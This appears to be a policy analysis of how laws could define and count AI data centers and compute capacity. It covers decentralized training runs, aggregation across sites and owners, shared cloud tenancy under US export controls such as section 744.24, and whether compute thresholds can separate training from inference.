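The table compares the largest training runs conducted over the internet with Grok 4, a frontier model that xAI released in 2025. The first three totals use a standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Participants | Total FLOP | Grok 4's total is larger by |
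|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 times |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with at least 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,100 times |
| Grok 4 | Not published | Not published | One company | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

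The participants in INTELLECT-1 trained separately for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent 7 minutes exchanging data at 8 bits per number. They were therefore training for 84 percent of each cycle. Epoch AI thinks newer methods could avoid most of the 7-minute pause by sending data during training.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest and newest of these runs, in which participants trained a model over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they liked. They exchanged data after every 30 training steps and sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model, using 14 bits for each change and its position. One participant's update was about 2 gigabytes, whereas sending every change as a 32-bit number would have taken 288 gigabytes.

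The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much data, scored 65.6 percent. The model did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, including one of everyday reasoning, where it scored 80.6 percent to Llama 2's 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is still far weaker than a frontier model in 2026.

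Training Covenant-72B took about a fortieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. The gap with the newest models is probably wider than the table shows, because frontier training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. But Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had been growing about twentyfold a year since 2020. If both trends continued from December 2025, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

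Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training will reach frontier scale, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. It considers two existing networks for comparison. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough to repeat the GPT-4 training computation in roughly 100 days. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a frontier AI site. From these examples, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The range is wide because neither project is much like AI training, where participants have to exchange far more data.

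Training over the internet is not yet a problem for a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest active network achieved 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s in practice. At 30 percent utilization, its peak would be 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 3 percent of the limit, even if a rule treated all the participants as one data center. At MIRI's much lower limit, counting participants together would hardly matter, because each participant in Covenant-72B had eight B200s, equal to about 18 H100s, and would exceed the limit alone.

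### What a network boundary can measure

Google's four-region test used links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, well below the minimums of 25 to 300 Gbit/s in the US cluster definitions and MIRI's draft treaty. Under any of these minimums, the four regions would count as separate clusters, even though their machines trained one model together. MIRI's draft could still cover them because it has a separate condition for machines networked to perform workloads together.

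Lowering the minimum to 2 Gbit/s would not help much. Many data centers already have connections that fast, whether they train AI or host websites, so the rule would count unrelated sites as one data center. No single speed distinguishes sites used together for training from sites that could merely exchange data.

A high bandwidth minimum is still useful for finding sites that can synchronize a very large model at every step. The trillion-parameter example needed 64 terabits per second, far more than an ordinary business connection provides. A company that installs such a link between two AI sites probably intends to use them together. Building a new route also requires permits, construction crews and special equipment, which leave records a regulator could check.

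The same minimum bandwidth can't apply both within a site and between sites. In the example, the two distant buildings hold about 26,700 B300s, so a link of 64 terabits per second provides only 2.4 Gbit/s per chip. Inside a Fairwater site, each chip has 800 Gbit/s. The executive order's 100 Gbit/s made sense for machines in one room, but the natural measure for a long-distance link is its total bandwidth. That minimum would need regular updates as models grow, because a model with ten times as many parameters has ten times as much data to exchange.

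Drafters also have to decide what counts as a connection. The participants in Covenant-72B had no direct links to each other and exchanged updates by uploading them to, and downloading them from, a commercial storage service. A rule that required a direct link would not cover this arrangement, while a rule that accepted any indirect connection would again cover the whole internet.

### Adding up what one company owns or controls

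Drawing the boundary around the owner avoids these technical questions. The company counts all its chips, wherever they are, and the total stays the same if it moves a building or replaces a cable. Companies already keep purchase records and inventories for their accounts, so the total should be easy to calculate and audit.

The rule has to count more than the chips held by a single legal entity. If each of the five buildings belonged to a different subsidiary, every subsidiary would be at 30 percent of the limit. A test based on control would add up the capacity of all the companies under one parent. The details of that test matter most for joint ventures. Suppose two companies each own half of the five-building cluster. If each counts only its own share, both are at 7.5 × 10^19, or 75 percent of the limit, and neither has to report. If each counts the whole cluster, the regulator receives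 two reports on the same machines. Assigning the whole cluster to the company that operates it would produce one complete report.

However, ownership is a poor guide to what machines can do together. A company might have 20 sites on three continents that have never shared a task. Large cloud companies would always exceed 10^20, so for them, counting all of an owner's machines as one data center wouldn't distinguish a huge training cluster from a collection of modest ones. This definition is acceptable for customer checks but much less helpful for an inspector who has to choose which site to visit.

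A boundary based on ownership also misses partnerships. If the company in the example sold the two distant buildings but kept training with them under a contract, neither owner would reach the limit. Covenant-72B is an extreme case. It was designed so that no single company owned most of the system, and its smallest participants each had a peak of 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 0.02 percent of 10^20 FLOP/s.

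### Adding up machines that share a training job

A drafter could instead add together all machines that help train the same model, regardless of who owns them or where they are. This comes closest to what a rule about frontier training is meant to regulate. It would cover the five buildings in every arrangement where they trained a model together, including the one with two owners.

A training job is hard to measure because its size can change during the run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested a system that always had four groups of chips and at times used spare capacity to grow to as many as 16. Growing to 16 groups cut the training time by 38 percent. If each group had a peak of 2 × 10^19 operations per second, the system's peak would be 8 × 10^19 for part of the day and 3.2 × 10^20 for the rest. The law would have to specify whether to count the maximum rate, the average rate or the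 total number of operations in the run.

The rule would also have to say which work belongs to the job. Developers increasingly train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding the better attempts, a method known as reinforcement learning. The machines that produce the attempts don't need to update the model, so they can be almost anywhere. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run with more than 800 nodes, the machines producing attempts used about four times as much computing power as those updating the model. A rule that counted only the updating would leave out about four-fifths of the work.

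The rule is also hard to apply to a building under construction, as is the Moratorium Act's use test. Between jobs, the five buildings would again count as five separate data centers. A drafter could instead refer to machines that "can" share a job, but that brings back the question of how fast the network has to be.

The new US export control on remote access has a broader test, under which linked sites can also count together if they balance workloads as a unified whole. Microsoft says its AI WAN lets it allocate different kinds of work among its sites, so Wisconsin and Atlanta could count as one data center even if each always trained its own model. This test is reasonable for a rule about how much computing power a customer can reach, but it would exaggerate what the sites had done together if used in a rule about the size of training runs.

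Someone also has to be responsible for reporting a shared job. When the job runs on a company's own network, the company is responsible. In Covenant-72B, a validator scored the participants' updates and chose which ones to include in each round. The operator of such a coordinating system would know more about the total than any participant, so it would be the most practical choice to report the job. In a system with several independent coordinators, a regulator might have no single organization to ask.

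### The cost for companies with many small sites

Adding up sites can burden a company that has many of them. Suppose a company serves customers from 500 small sites with 250 H100s each. Each site has a peak of 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which is 0.25% of the limit. Together, the sites reach 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so the company exceeds the limit under an owner boundary but has nothing to report under a building or campus boundary.

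The burden depends on what the company has to report. A single company-wide total might take a few days a year, since the inventory already exists. But if the law required a separate quarterly report for each site, and each report took four hours, the company would spend 8,000 hours a year. BIS expected its 2024 proposal to take the entire industry 5,000 hours a year. The company with five large buildings would spend 80 hours, although it has slightly more computing capacity.

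Inspections would make the difference larger. A team that visited one small site every working day would need about two years to visit all 500. These numbers are illustrative because searches found no published estimate of what an aggregation rule would cost such a company.

A minimum size per site would remove most of the burden. If the rule ignored sites below 1 percent of the limit, or about 1,000 H100s, it would exclude all 500 small sites but still count the five large buildings. The regulator would have no information about a company with 125,000 H100s, which is a loss if the rule is meant to show where computing capacity is.

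The loss is smaller if the purpose is to find places where someone could train a frontier model. Epoch AI's estimate, extended to 500 sites, implies that training across all of them would take about 3.4 times as much computation as training in one place. The company's 1.2 × 10^20 would be equivalent to less than 4 × 10^19 at a single site, well under the limit. The estimate is based on tests with no more than eight sites, so the true figure could be quite different, and better methods could reduce it.

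A law could also require a company to report one total for all its chips, but give addresses and network details only for sites above the minimum size. The company with 500 small sites would then file a single number, and the regulator could ask for more detail if that number grew quickly or if the company began training a model across the sites.

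## Who is covered when many customers share a data center?

A company may run more than 100,000 AI chips on one network and rent them to dozens of customers, each of whom can use only a fraction of the chips. A rule based on the site's total computing capacity covers the data center, but one based on how much any single customer can use may not. Sharing also splits the information a regulator needs among several companies.

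### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who controls the network | Who sees the workload | Who could answer a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own site | The company | The company | The company | The company, on everything |
| Shared cloud | The provider | The provider | Each customer; the provider sees chips, hours and traffic | The provider on capacity and customers, each customer on purpose |
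| Colocation | Each customer | Usually each customer | Each customer; the landlord sees power use | Each customer on its machines, the landlord on its tenants |
| Whole site leased to one AI developer | Usually a cloud company | The chip owner or the developer, depending on the lease | The developer; the chip owner sees chips and hours | The chip owner on capacity, the developer on purpose |

Heim and colleagues count a company that mainly supplies itself, such as Meta, as a compute provider. Otherwise, an AI company could escape the rules for cloud customers by describing its own work as internal.

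A leased site can look the same from the outside as a company's own site, since only one developer's models run there. But at a leased site, a regulator can check the developer's answers against the chip owner's billing records, while at a company's own site, all the records come from the company under investigation.

Colocation can hide a second layer of customers, because a tenant may be a cloud company that rents its machines to others. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that uses chips in Southeast Asian data centers to provide computing power to Chinese firms. US agencies are investigating Megaspeed over possible export violations. If other companies own those data centers, a regulator who questioned only the owners might never learn who used the chips.

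### One site under three tests

Suppose a provider has 120,000 H100s on one fast network, with a combined peak of about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At first, it rents them to 40 customers, the largest of which has 10,000 chips while the others have an average of about 2,800. Later, the provider leases the whole site to one AI developer. The table applies three tests to both arrangements, all using the 2023 executive order's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s.

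| Test | 40 customers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capacity: all the chips on the site | 1.2 × 10^20, over | 1.2 × 10^20, over |
| Allocation: the most that one customer can use | 9.9 × 10^18, under | 1.2 × 10^20, over |
| Actual use: all the chips working on the largest job | At most 9.9 × 10^18, under | Over if the job uses at least 101,000 chips |

The lease doesn't change the result of the capacity test, and an inspector can check that result by counting chips. But the test puts a provider with 40 small customers in the same category as a company training a frontier model.

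The allocation test separates the two cases, but a customer under the limit can still have significant computing power. At 40 percent utilization, the largest of the 40 customers could repeat the GPT-4 training computation in about 58 days.

The law would also have to specify what a customer "can use." The largest customer may reserve 10,000 chips but also have permission to borrow idle ones. If 30 percent of the other customers' 110,000 chips are idle on a Sunday, it could use 43,000 that day. A provider could remove the ambiguity by writing a maximum into each contract and enforcing it in software. The test also needs to count customers under common control together, or a developer could avoid coverage by renting the whole site through twelve subsidiaries with 10,000 chips each.

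The actual-use test comes closest to what regulators care about, but its result can change from one job to the next. If the developer kept 20,000 chips to serve its users and trained on the other 100,000, its largest job would reach 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 1 percent below the limit. Like the Moratorium Act's use test, the actual-use test is hard to apply before a site is running.

"Actual use" could also mean the speed that the chips achieve in practice. At 40 percent utilization, all 120,000 chips achieve only 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so the developer would never reach the limit. Achieving 10^20 FLOP/s would take about 250,000 H100s. Changing the rule from capacity to achieved speed without lowering the limit would therefore more than double the size of the smallest cluster covered.

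Adding up each customer's operations over a period avoids this problem. In 90 days at 40 percent utilization, the developer would perform about 3.7 × 10^26 operations and the largest of the 40 customers about 3.1 × 10^25. A limit of 10^26 operations per customer per quarter would separate them, but the regulator would find out that the developer had exceeded it only after the work was done.

### Should sharing affect the definition or only the duties?

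One argument for including shared access in the definition is that a rule on frontier training is meant to address the danger of one organization having a huge amount of computing power, and in the 40-customer case no organization does. If the law required every covered site to have security fit for a frontier model, a university renting 200 chips would help pay for protection it didn't need. A definition that considered how computing power is divided among customers would also give providers a reason to limit how much any one customer can use, which a regulator might welcome.

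The main objection is that tenancy can change overnight, because on a single network the provider can reassign chips through software without moving machines or laying cable. Using all 120,000 chips at 40 percent utilization, the developer would need about 24 days to perform 10^26 operations. It could start a training run of that size just after one quarterly report and finish well before the next. If the law counted customers only on the reporting date, both reports could show 40 customers and no covered site.

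A single customer probably couldn't take over most large sites overnight. A provider can't evict 39 customers who have paid for a year, though customers who pay by the hour have less protection. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, leasing the whole site would cost about $2.1 billion a year, and such a deal would normally take weeks to negotiate. The law could require the provider to notify the regulator before any customer's allocation passed the limit, and count each customer's highest allocation during the quarter instead of the allocation on the last day.

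But a notice requirement works only if the provider already has a duty to the regulator. If the site isn't an AI data center until one customer can use most of it, the provider has no reason to register beforehand, and the regulator may not know whom to watch. This is a strong reason to define an AI data center by its capacity and use tenancy to decide who has further duties. The provider of the 120,000 chips would register the site once. When the developer moved in, the provider would report the lease, and the developer would become responsible for answering questions about its model.

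Under this solution, the law would label the 40-customer site an AI data center of frontier size, and legislators might later attach heavier duties to that label without noticing that it includes shared sites. The solution also fits poorly with rules meant to keep certain customers away from certain chips, because those rules have to apply based partly on who the customer is.

### What is in force

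US rules and bills have dealt with tenants in several ways, and the legal status of some was confusing for more than a year. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Measure | What it depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification proposal, January 2024 | Whether a US cloud company's customer is foreign | No final rule known |
| SB 1047 | How much computing a customer uses | Vetoed, September 2024 |
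| Data Center Validated End User program | Approval of the operator, its sites and its safeguards | Removed, November 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule's location caps | Where a company's chips are | Not enforced from May 2025; removed, November 2026 |
| License rule for buyers with Chinese parents | Where the buyer's ultimate parent is based | In force |
| Section 744.24 | Which customers a data center serves, and how much they get | In force since November 19, 2026 |
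| Remote Access Security Act | Whether a foreign person uses US technology over a network | Passed by the House, not by the Senate |

### Customer checks at cloud companies

BIS's January 2024 proposal would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. It set no minimum number of chips, so companies would have had to check even a foreigner renting one small virtual machine. The proposal also called for reports when a foreign customer's work could include training a large model useful for cyberattacks.

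BIS didn't need to define a data center because the duty applied to the provider. But the requirement would have revealed little about the example site. If the developer that leased all 120,000 chips were American, the provider would not have had to check it. Heim and colleagues suggest extending the checks to domestic customers whose use reaches the level of frontier AI.

California's SB 1047 came closer to that suggestion, because its checks would have covered both American and foreign customers, but only those using enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator would have had to ask about identity, payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's resources quickly.

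The bill didn't say how quickly the customer had to be able to train the model. The largest of the 40 customers would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, compared with 24 days for the developer. Even a customer with a few hundred chips could perform that many, given enough years. A similar rule could avoid this problem by setting its threshold as the number of operations a customer can perform in, say, 90 days.

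### Approved data centers and the 2025 caps

BIS created the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) program in October 2024 to let approved operators in certain countries receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) required an applicant to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it, and to describe how it controlled its tenants' access. The applicant's national government also had to give assurances about how the technology would be used.

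Approved operators would report twice a year on their chip inventory, who their customers were and how those customers were using the computing power. They also had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS could set further conditions, such as a limit on the computing power available to organizations or countries of concern.

Under this approach, a change of tenants affected what the operator reported but not whether the site was in the program. If the example site were abroad and one developer replaced its 40 customers, BIS might not find out for up to six months, unless the approval required earlier notice.

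In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added controls on chips and on the weights (learned parameters) of certain closed models. It also split the data center program in two and added location caps. A qualifying company from the United States or one of 18 close partner countries could keep at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside those 19 countries, and at most 7 percent in any single other country. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

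These caps counted chips by owner and location, regardless of who rented them. For example, a company that wanted to keep 120,000 H100s in Brazil would have needed at least 1.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, whether it rented the Brazilian chips to 40 local hospitals or to one AI developer. SIA (2025), the US semiconductor industry's trade association, objected to country quotas that applied "regardless of use case or cluster size." The objection is fair if the aim is to stop dangerous training runs, but the caps were also meant to keep most of the world's AI capacity in the United States and allied countries.

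According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies generally had to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, but most of the text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, so someone reading them in mid-2026 could easily have thought BIS was enforcing the caps. The National Law Review reports that BIS removed the country tiers, the control on model weights and the Data Center VEU program on November 19. The older, general VEU program remains.

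### Buyers and renters with Chinese parents

Dropping the 2025 Diffusion Rule without deleting it also confused exporters about an earlier requirement. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another restricted country, even if the company operates elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement to another section, and exporters wondered whether the requirement had lapsed too. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS said that it still applied, but that genuine data center operators that complied with the regulations did not have to stop using chips they already had (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

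The license requirement applied clearly to companies that obtained chips, but much less clearly to companies that rented them. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a license to receive 10,000 H100s, but it could apparently rent the same chips from a Singapore cloud company without one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the gap to the 2023 phrase "for an entity," which didn't expressly include delivering computing power as a service. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the ranking of AI chip importers as companies there built data centers for customers in China.

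BIS closed most of the gap in November 2026 with section 744.24, a new control on data centers that serve restricted customers. Its limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. If the 120,000-chip site were outside the United States and one Chinese-owned company rented 1,000 of its chips, the control would apply even though that customer had less than 1 percent of the total. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier who knew about the customer would need a license for the site's next shipment of advanced chips, even if other customers were going to use them.

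A small tenant can therefore change the legal position of the whole site. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest. That might protect the other sites from the license requirement, but companies would then be building their networks partly around who their tenants are.

Some law firms summarize the limit as applying to computing power for "a company" from a restricted country, while others write "companies." If ten unrelated Chinese firms rented 100 H100s each, every firm would be far below the limit of 750, but together they would exceed it. An operator would need to know which reading BIS intends before setting limits for its customers.

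The new control also applies to changes after delivery, so it addresses the objection about changing tenants. Data centers that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this period.

Section 744.24 also has one exception based on actual use. A restricted company can rent above the limit if it uses the computing power only for a commercial recommender system and someone notifies BIS. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes such systems as ones that suggest products or content based on information such as past purchases. The same chips could switch from recommending videos to training a language model, so the exception depends on somebody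 checking what the customer runs.

NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia will no longer sell AI chips to buyers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. Nvidia's test is based on a share and the BIS limit is a fixed amount, so a buyer can pass one and fail the other. A buyer with 120,000 H100s that rented 10,000 to Chinese firms would pass Nvidia's test at 8 percent but would be renting out 13 times the BIS limit. A buyer with 1,000 chips that rented 600 to Chinese firms would fail Nvidia's test but stay under the BIS limit.

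### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside the export rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now says that supplying chips abroad for Chinese renters has required a license since 2023, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Anyone who copies section 744.24 may therefore face a challenge to its legal basis.

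The Remote Access Security Act would give clearer authority to control remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The congressional summary on CongressDocket defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from a different location. The definition has no minimum amount of computing and doesn't mention data centers. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) adds that the controls require a determination that using the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

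The new control in section 744.24 seems not to apply when a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in Texas, because nobody exports a chip. Under the bill, BIS could regulate that rental because the user is foreign and is not where the chips are. The 2024 customer-identification proposal would at least have required the Texas provider to identify the customer.

*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, announced a Senate version, which is about access through cloud infrastructure. The IAPS policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that this version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. The Senate had not passed either version by mid-November, and both will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027.

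Another bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A voluntary system doesn't need an exact definition of a covered site, but a provider that earns a lot from a suspicious customer has little reason to take part.

### What compute providers can see and verify

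All of these rules assume that someone at the site knows who the customers are and roughly what they are doing. Heim and colleagues examined this assumption and concluded that a provider can probably recognize large-scale training from billing and technical data, and also measure how much computing the work has used.

A provider can't verify much more without access to the customer's code and data. It can't confirm what kind of data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else, but they say the technique needs further research.

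In the 40-customer case, the provider could therefore tell a regulator that its largest customer had used 10,000 chips for 60 days, probably to train one model. It couldn't say whether the model was for drug discovery or cyberattacks. It also couldn't see that the same customer was renting 10,000 more chips from each of eleven other companies. Only a regulator that received reports from all twelve companies could calculate the customer's total.

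Providers also know little about their customers' customers. Katten explain that section 744.24 applies to companies that train or provide models for a restricted company. If the developer that leased the whole site trained a model for a Chinese firm, the chip owner might see only an ordinary customer from an allied country. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need. In a colocation building, the landlord would know even less, because it doesn't run the machines or bill for their use.

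Airlines and banks already have similar duties, as Heim and colleagues point out. Airlines verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding in certain cases, and banks must check customers to prevent money laundering. The comparison works well for identity checks but less well for judging what a customer is doing, because airlines don't have to infer passengers' plans from indirect evidence such as the amount of luggage they bring.

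Customers could also move to countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues therefore consider international adoption essential, but they also warn that foreign governments may hesitate to use US providers that report to the US government. BIS can influence foreign data centers because they need US chips, but domestic regulators in most countries have no such leverage.

The privacy objection applies even to records that contain no code. A rival that saw a company suddenly go from using 2,000 chips to 10,000 could infer that it was about to train a new model. Some cloud companies also develop AI, so they could learn about their competitors from the same records. Cloud companies already hold much of this information for billing, but a legal duty would make them keep it longer, analyze it more closely and pass some of it on.

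Heim and colleagues answer that the duties should apply only to customers whose work costs at least tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and that records should contain only high-level information. The cost threshold would exclude nearly all cloud customers. Their answer works for a rule like SB 1047, but not for the January 2024 proposal, which had no minimum size.

Section 744.24 creates a different privacy problem, because much of the checking falls on the companies that supply the chips. To show that they didn't know of a prohibited use, suppliers are supposed to keep records of the data center's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data center refuses to provide the information, the supplier has to assume a prohibited use. A chipmaker could then learn a lot about the customers of the cloud companies it sells to. A drafter could avoid this by having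 the cloud company send customer information directly to the regulator, which would tell the supplier only whether it could ship.

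## Can a threshold separate training facilities from inference hardware?

A threshold on computing capacity can distinguish a very large training site from a small site that serves users, but it can't show whether a very large site is training a model or serving one, because the chips and their theoretical peak performance are the same either way. A rule that treats the two uses differently needs another marker, such as interconnect speed, chip type, the operator's stated purpose or observation of the workload.

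### What each workload needs

Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, needs fast arithmetic and fast links among all the chips. For example, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection pre-trained its Beam model on 6,144 GB300s, which are B300s packaged with a central processor. Each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with others in its 72-chip rack, but only 400 Gbit/s, a 36th as much, with chips in other racks.

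Serving users depends more on memory. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. If an H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, reading those 70 gigabytes takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. The chip can use one reading to extend many answers, but it would need to work on about 300 answers at once to keep its arithmetic units busy, and it has only 10 gigabytes of memory left to hold those conversations. This is one reason providers spread a model over several chips.

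Serving a model can also take about as many chips as training it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In March 2025, the company disclosed that it served V3 and its reasoning model R1 with an average of about 1,800 H800s. Groups of 144 chips worked together to generate answers.

Reinforcement learning combines inference and training, since the model attempts problems and then learns from its better attempts. Generating attempts depends mainly on memory bandwidth, while updating the model needs fast arithmetic, according to *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026). Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for reinforcement learning and generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. Generation took up 80 to 84 percent of the chips, or 3.9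 to 5.4 chips for every one that updated the model.

| Work | Chips in a recent system | Links needed | Main limit on speed | Tolerance of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6,144 (Beam) | Fast links among all chips | Arithmetic and links | Low with standard methods |
| Reinforcement learning: updating | About 1,600 to 2,100 (Beam) | Fast links among all chips | Arithmetic and links | Low with standard methods |
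| Reinforcement learning: generating | About 8,400 to 8,900 (Beam) | Fast links within each copy of the model | Memory bandwidth | High |
| Serving users | About 1,800 on average (DeepSeek) | Fast links within each copy of the model | Memory bandwidth; arithmetic for long prompts | Moderate |

A data center's location doesn't reveal much about whether it is used for training or inference, because a company can put a huge inference site in the same remote places as a training site. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) rates training as very hard to relocate and inference as moderately portable, because inference has to stay close to users. Voice assistants do need to run close to users, but a signal crosses 3,000 kilometers of fiber in 15 milliseconds, and that delay doesn't matter to someone who waits ten minutes for an AI agent to finish a task.

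### Three cases against one limit

Suppose a law applies to any site with a peak performance of at least 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision. One company has 200 inference sites with 1,000 H100s each. Another trains models at a single site with 110,000 H100s and, after training ends, uses the whole site to serve users.

| Case | Peak per site | Share of the limit | Peak of all sites |
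|---|---|---|---|
| 200 inference sites | 9.9 × 10^17 | 1 percent | 2.0 × 10^20 |
| One training site | 1.1 × 10^20 | 109 percent | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| The same site, serving users | 1.1 × 10^20 | 109 percent | 1.1 × 10^20 |

The limit separates the first two cases because the training site has 110 times the capacity of any inference site. At 40 percent utilization, the training site could perform 10^26 operations in 27 days, while an inference site would need eight years. But this works only if the law counts each site separately. If it adds up all the sites a company owns, the company with the inference sites has nearly twice the capacity of the company that trains models.

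No threshold can separate the last two cases. Any threshold low enough to cover the site while it trains also covers it while it serves users, because the number of chips and their peak speed are the same.

### Interconnect speed

The standard servers in all three cases would probably meet the 100 Gbit/s condition in the 2023 executive order. The company would keep the same network when it switched from training to inference. Reflection uses the same kind of rack for training and for its main inference work.

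If the servers at a site can exchange only a few gigabits per second, the site can't pre-train a large model by standard methods, however many chips it has. An owner who planned only to serve small models might choose such a network to save money. But the largest models need fast links even for serving, so a fast network doesn't show that a site is meant for training. DeepSeek, for example, uses groups of 144 chips for serving.

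The US has already tried using interconnect speed to classify individual chips in its export controls. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was powerful and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia then made the H800, which exchanges 400, and DeepSeek used it to train V3. In October 2023, BIS replaced the test with simpler ones that don't consider interconnect speed (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

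### Chips made for inference

Some chips suit inference much better than training. Nvidia's H20, designed for China under the 2023 limits, has about 15 percent of the H100's 16-bit speed but more memory bandwidth. The table shows how much memory bandwidth a site could have before it reached 10^20.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (teraflops) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chips for 10^20 | Their combined bandwidth (TB/s) |
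|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 3.35 | 101,000 | 338,000 |
| H20 | 148 | 4 | 676,000 | 2,700,000 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 8 | 44,400 | 355,000 |

Under a limit in FLOP/s, an owner of H20s could have eight times as much memory bandwidth as an owner of H100s. The limit therefore greatly understates what H20s can do when they serve users or generate attempts for reinforcement learning. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had begun requiring a license to export the H20, or any chip with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China. The government later granted licenses for some sales.

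The H20 can also train models, though slowly. A site with 110,000 of them has a peak of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s and could repeat the GPT-4 training computation in about five weeks at 40 percent utilization. A law that exempted the H20 as an inference chip would also exempt this site.

The distinction is even weaker for most other chips. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) criticizes the industry for serving users on the H100s and similar AMD chips it bought for training. Google introduced its Ironwood TPU in 2025 as a chip for inference, but later promoted it for large-scale training as well. Amazon also serves users on its Trainium chip, despite naming it for training.

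Gaming chips are another problem for rules based on chip type. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) reports that some customers have connected large numbers of them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* concludes that Chinese organizations probably use such chips for small and moderate AI work, and estimates that a determined buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions over ten years. A list of "training chips" would have to include gaming chips, but it would then cover many gamers' computers unless the law also set a minimum number of chips.

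### Declared purpose

An operator could tell the regulator what a site is for. It can do this before there is a site to observe, and a false statement can carry a penalty. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could collect such declarations from customers and compare them with technical data.

But an honest declaration can soon be out of date, so the law would need to require notice before any change of use, as it would when one customer takes over a shared site.

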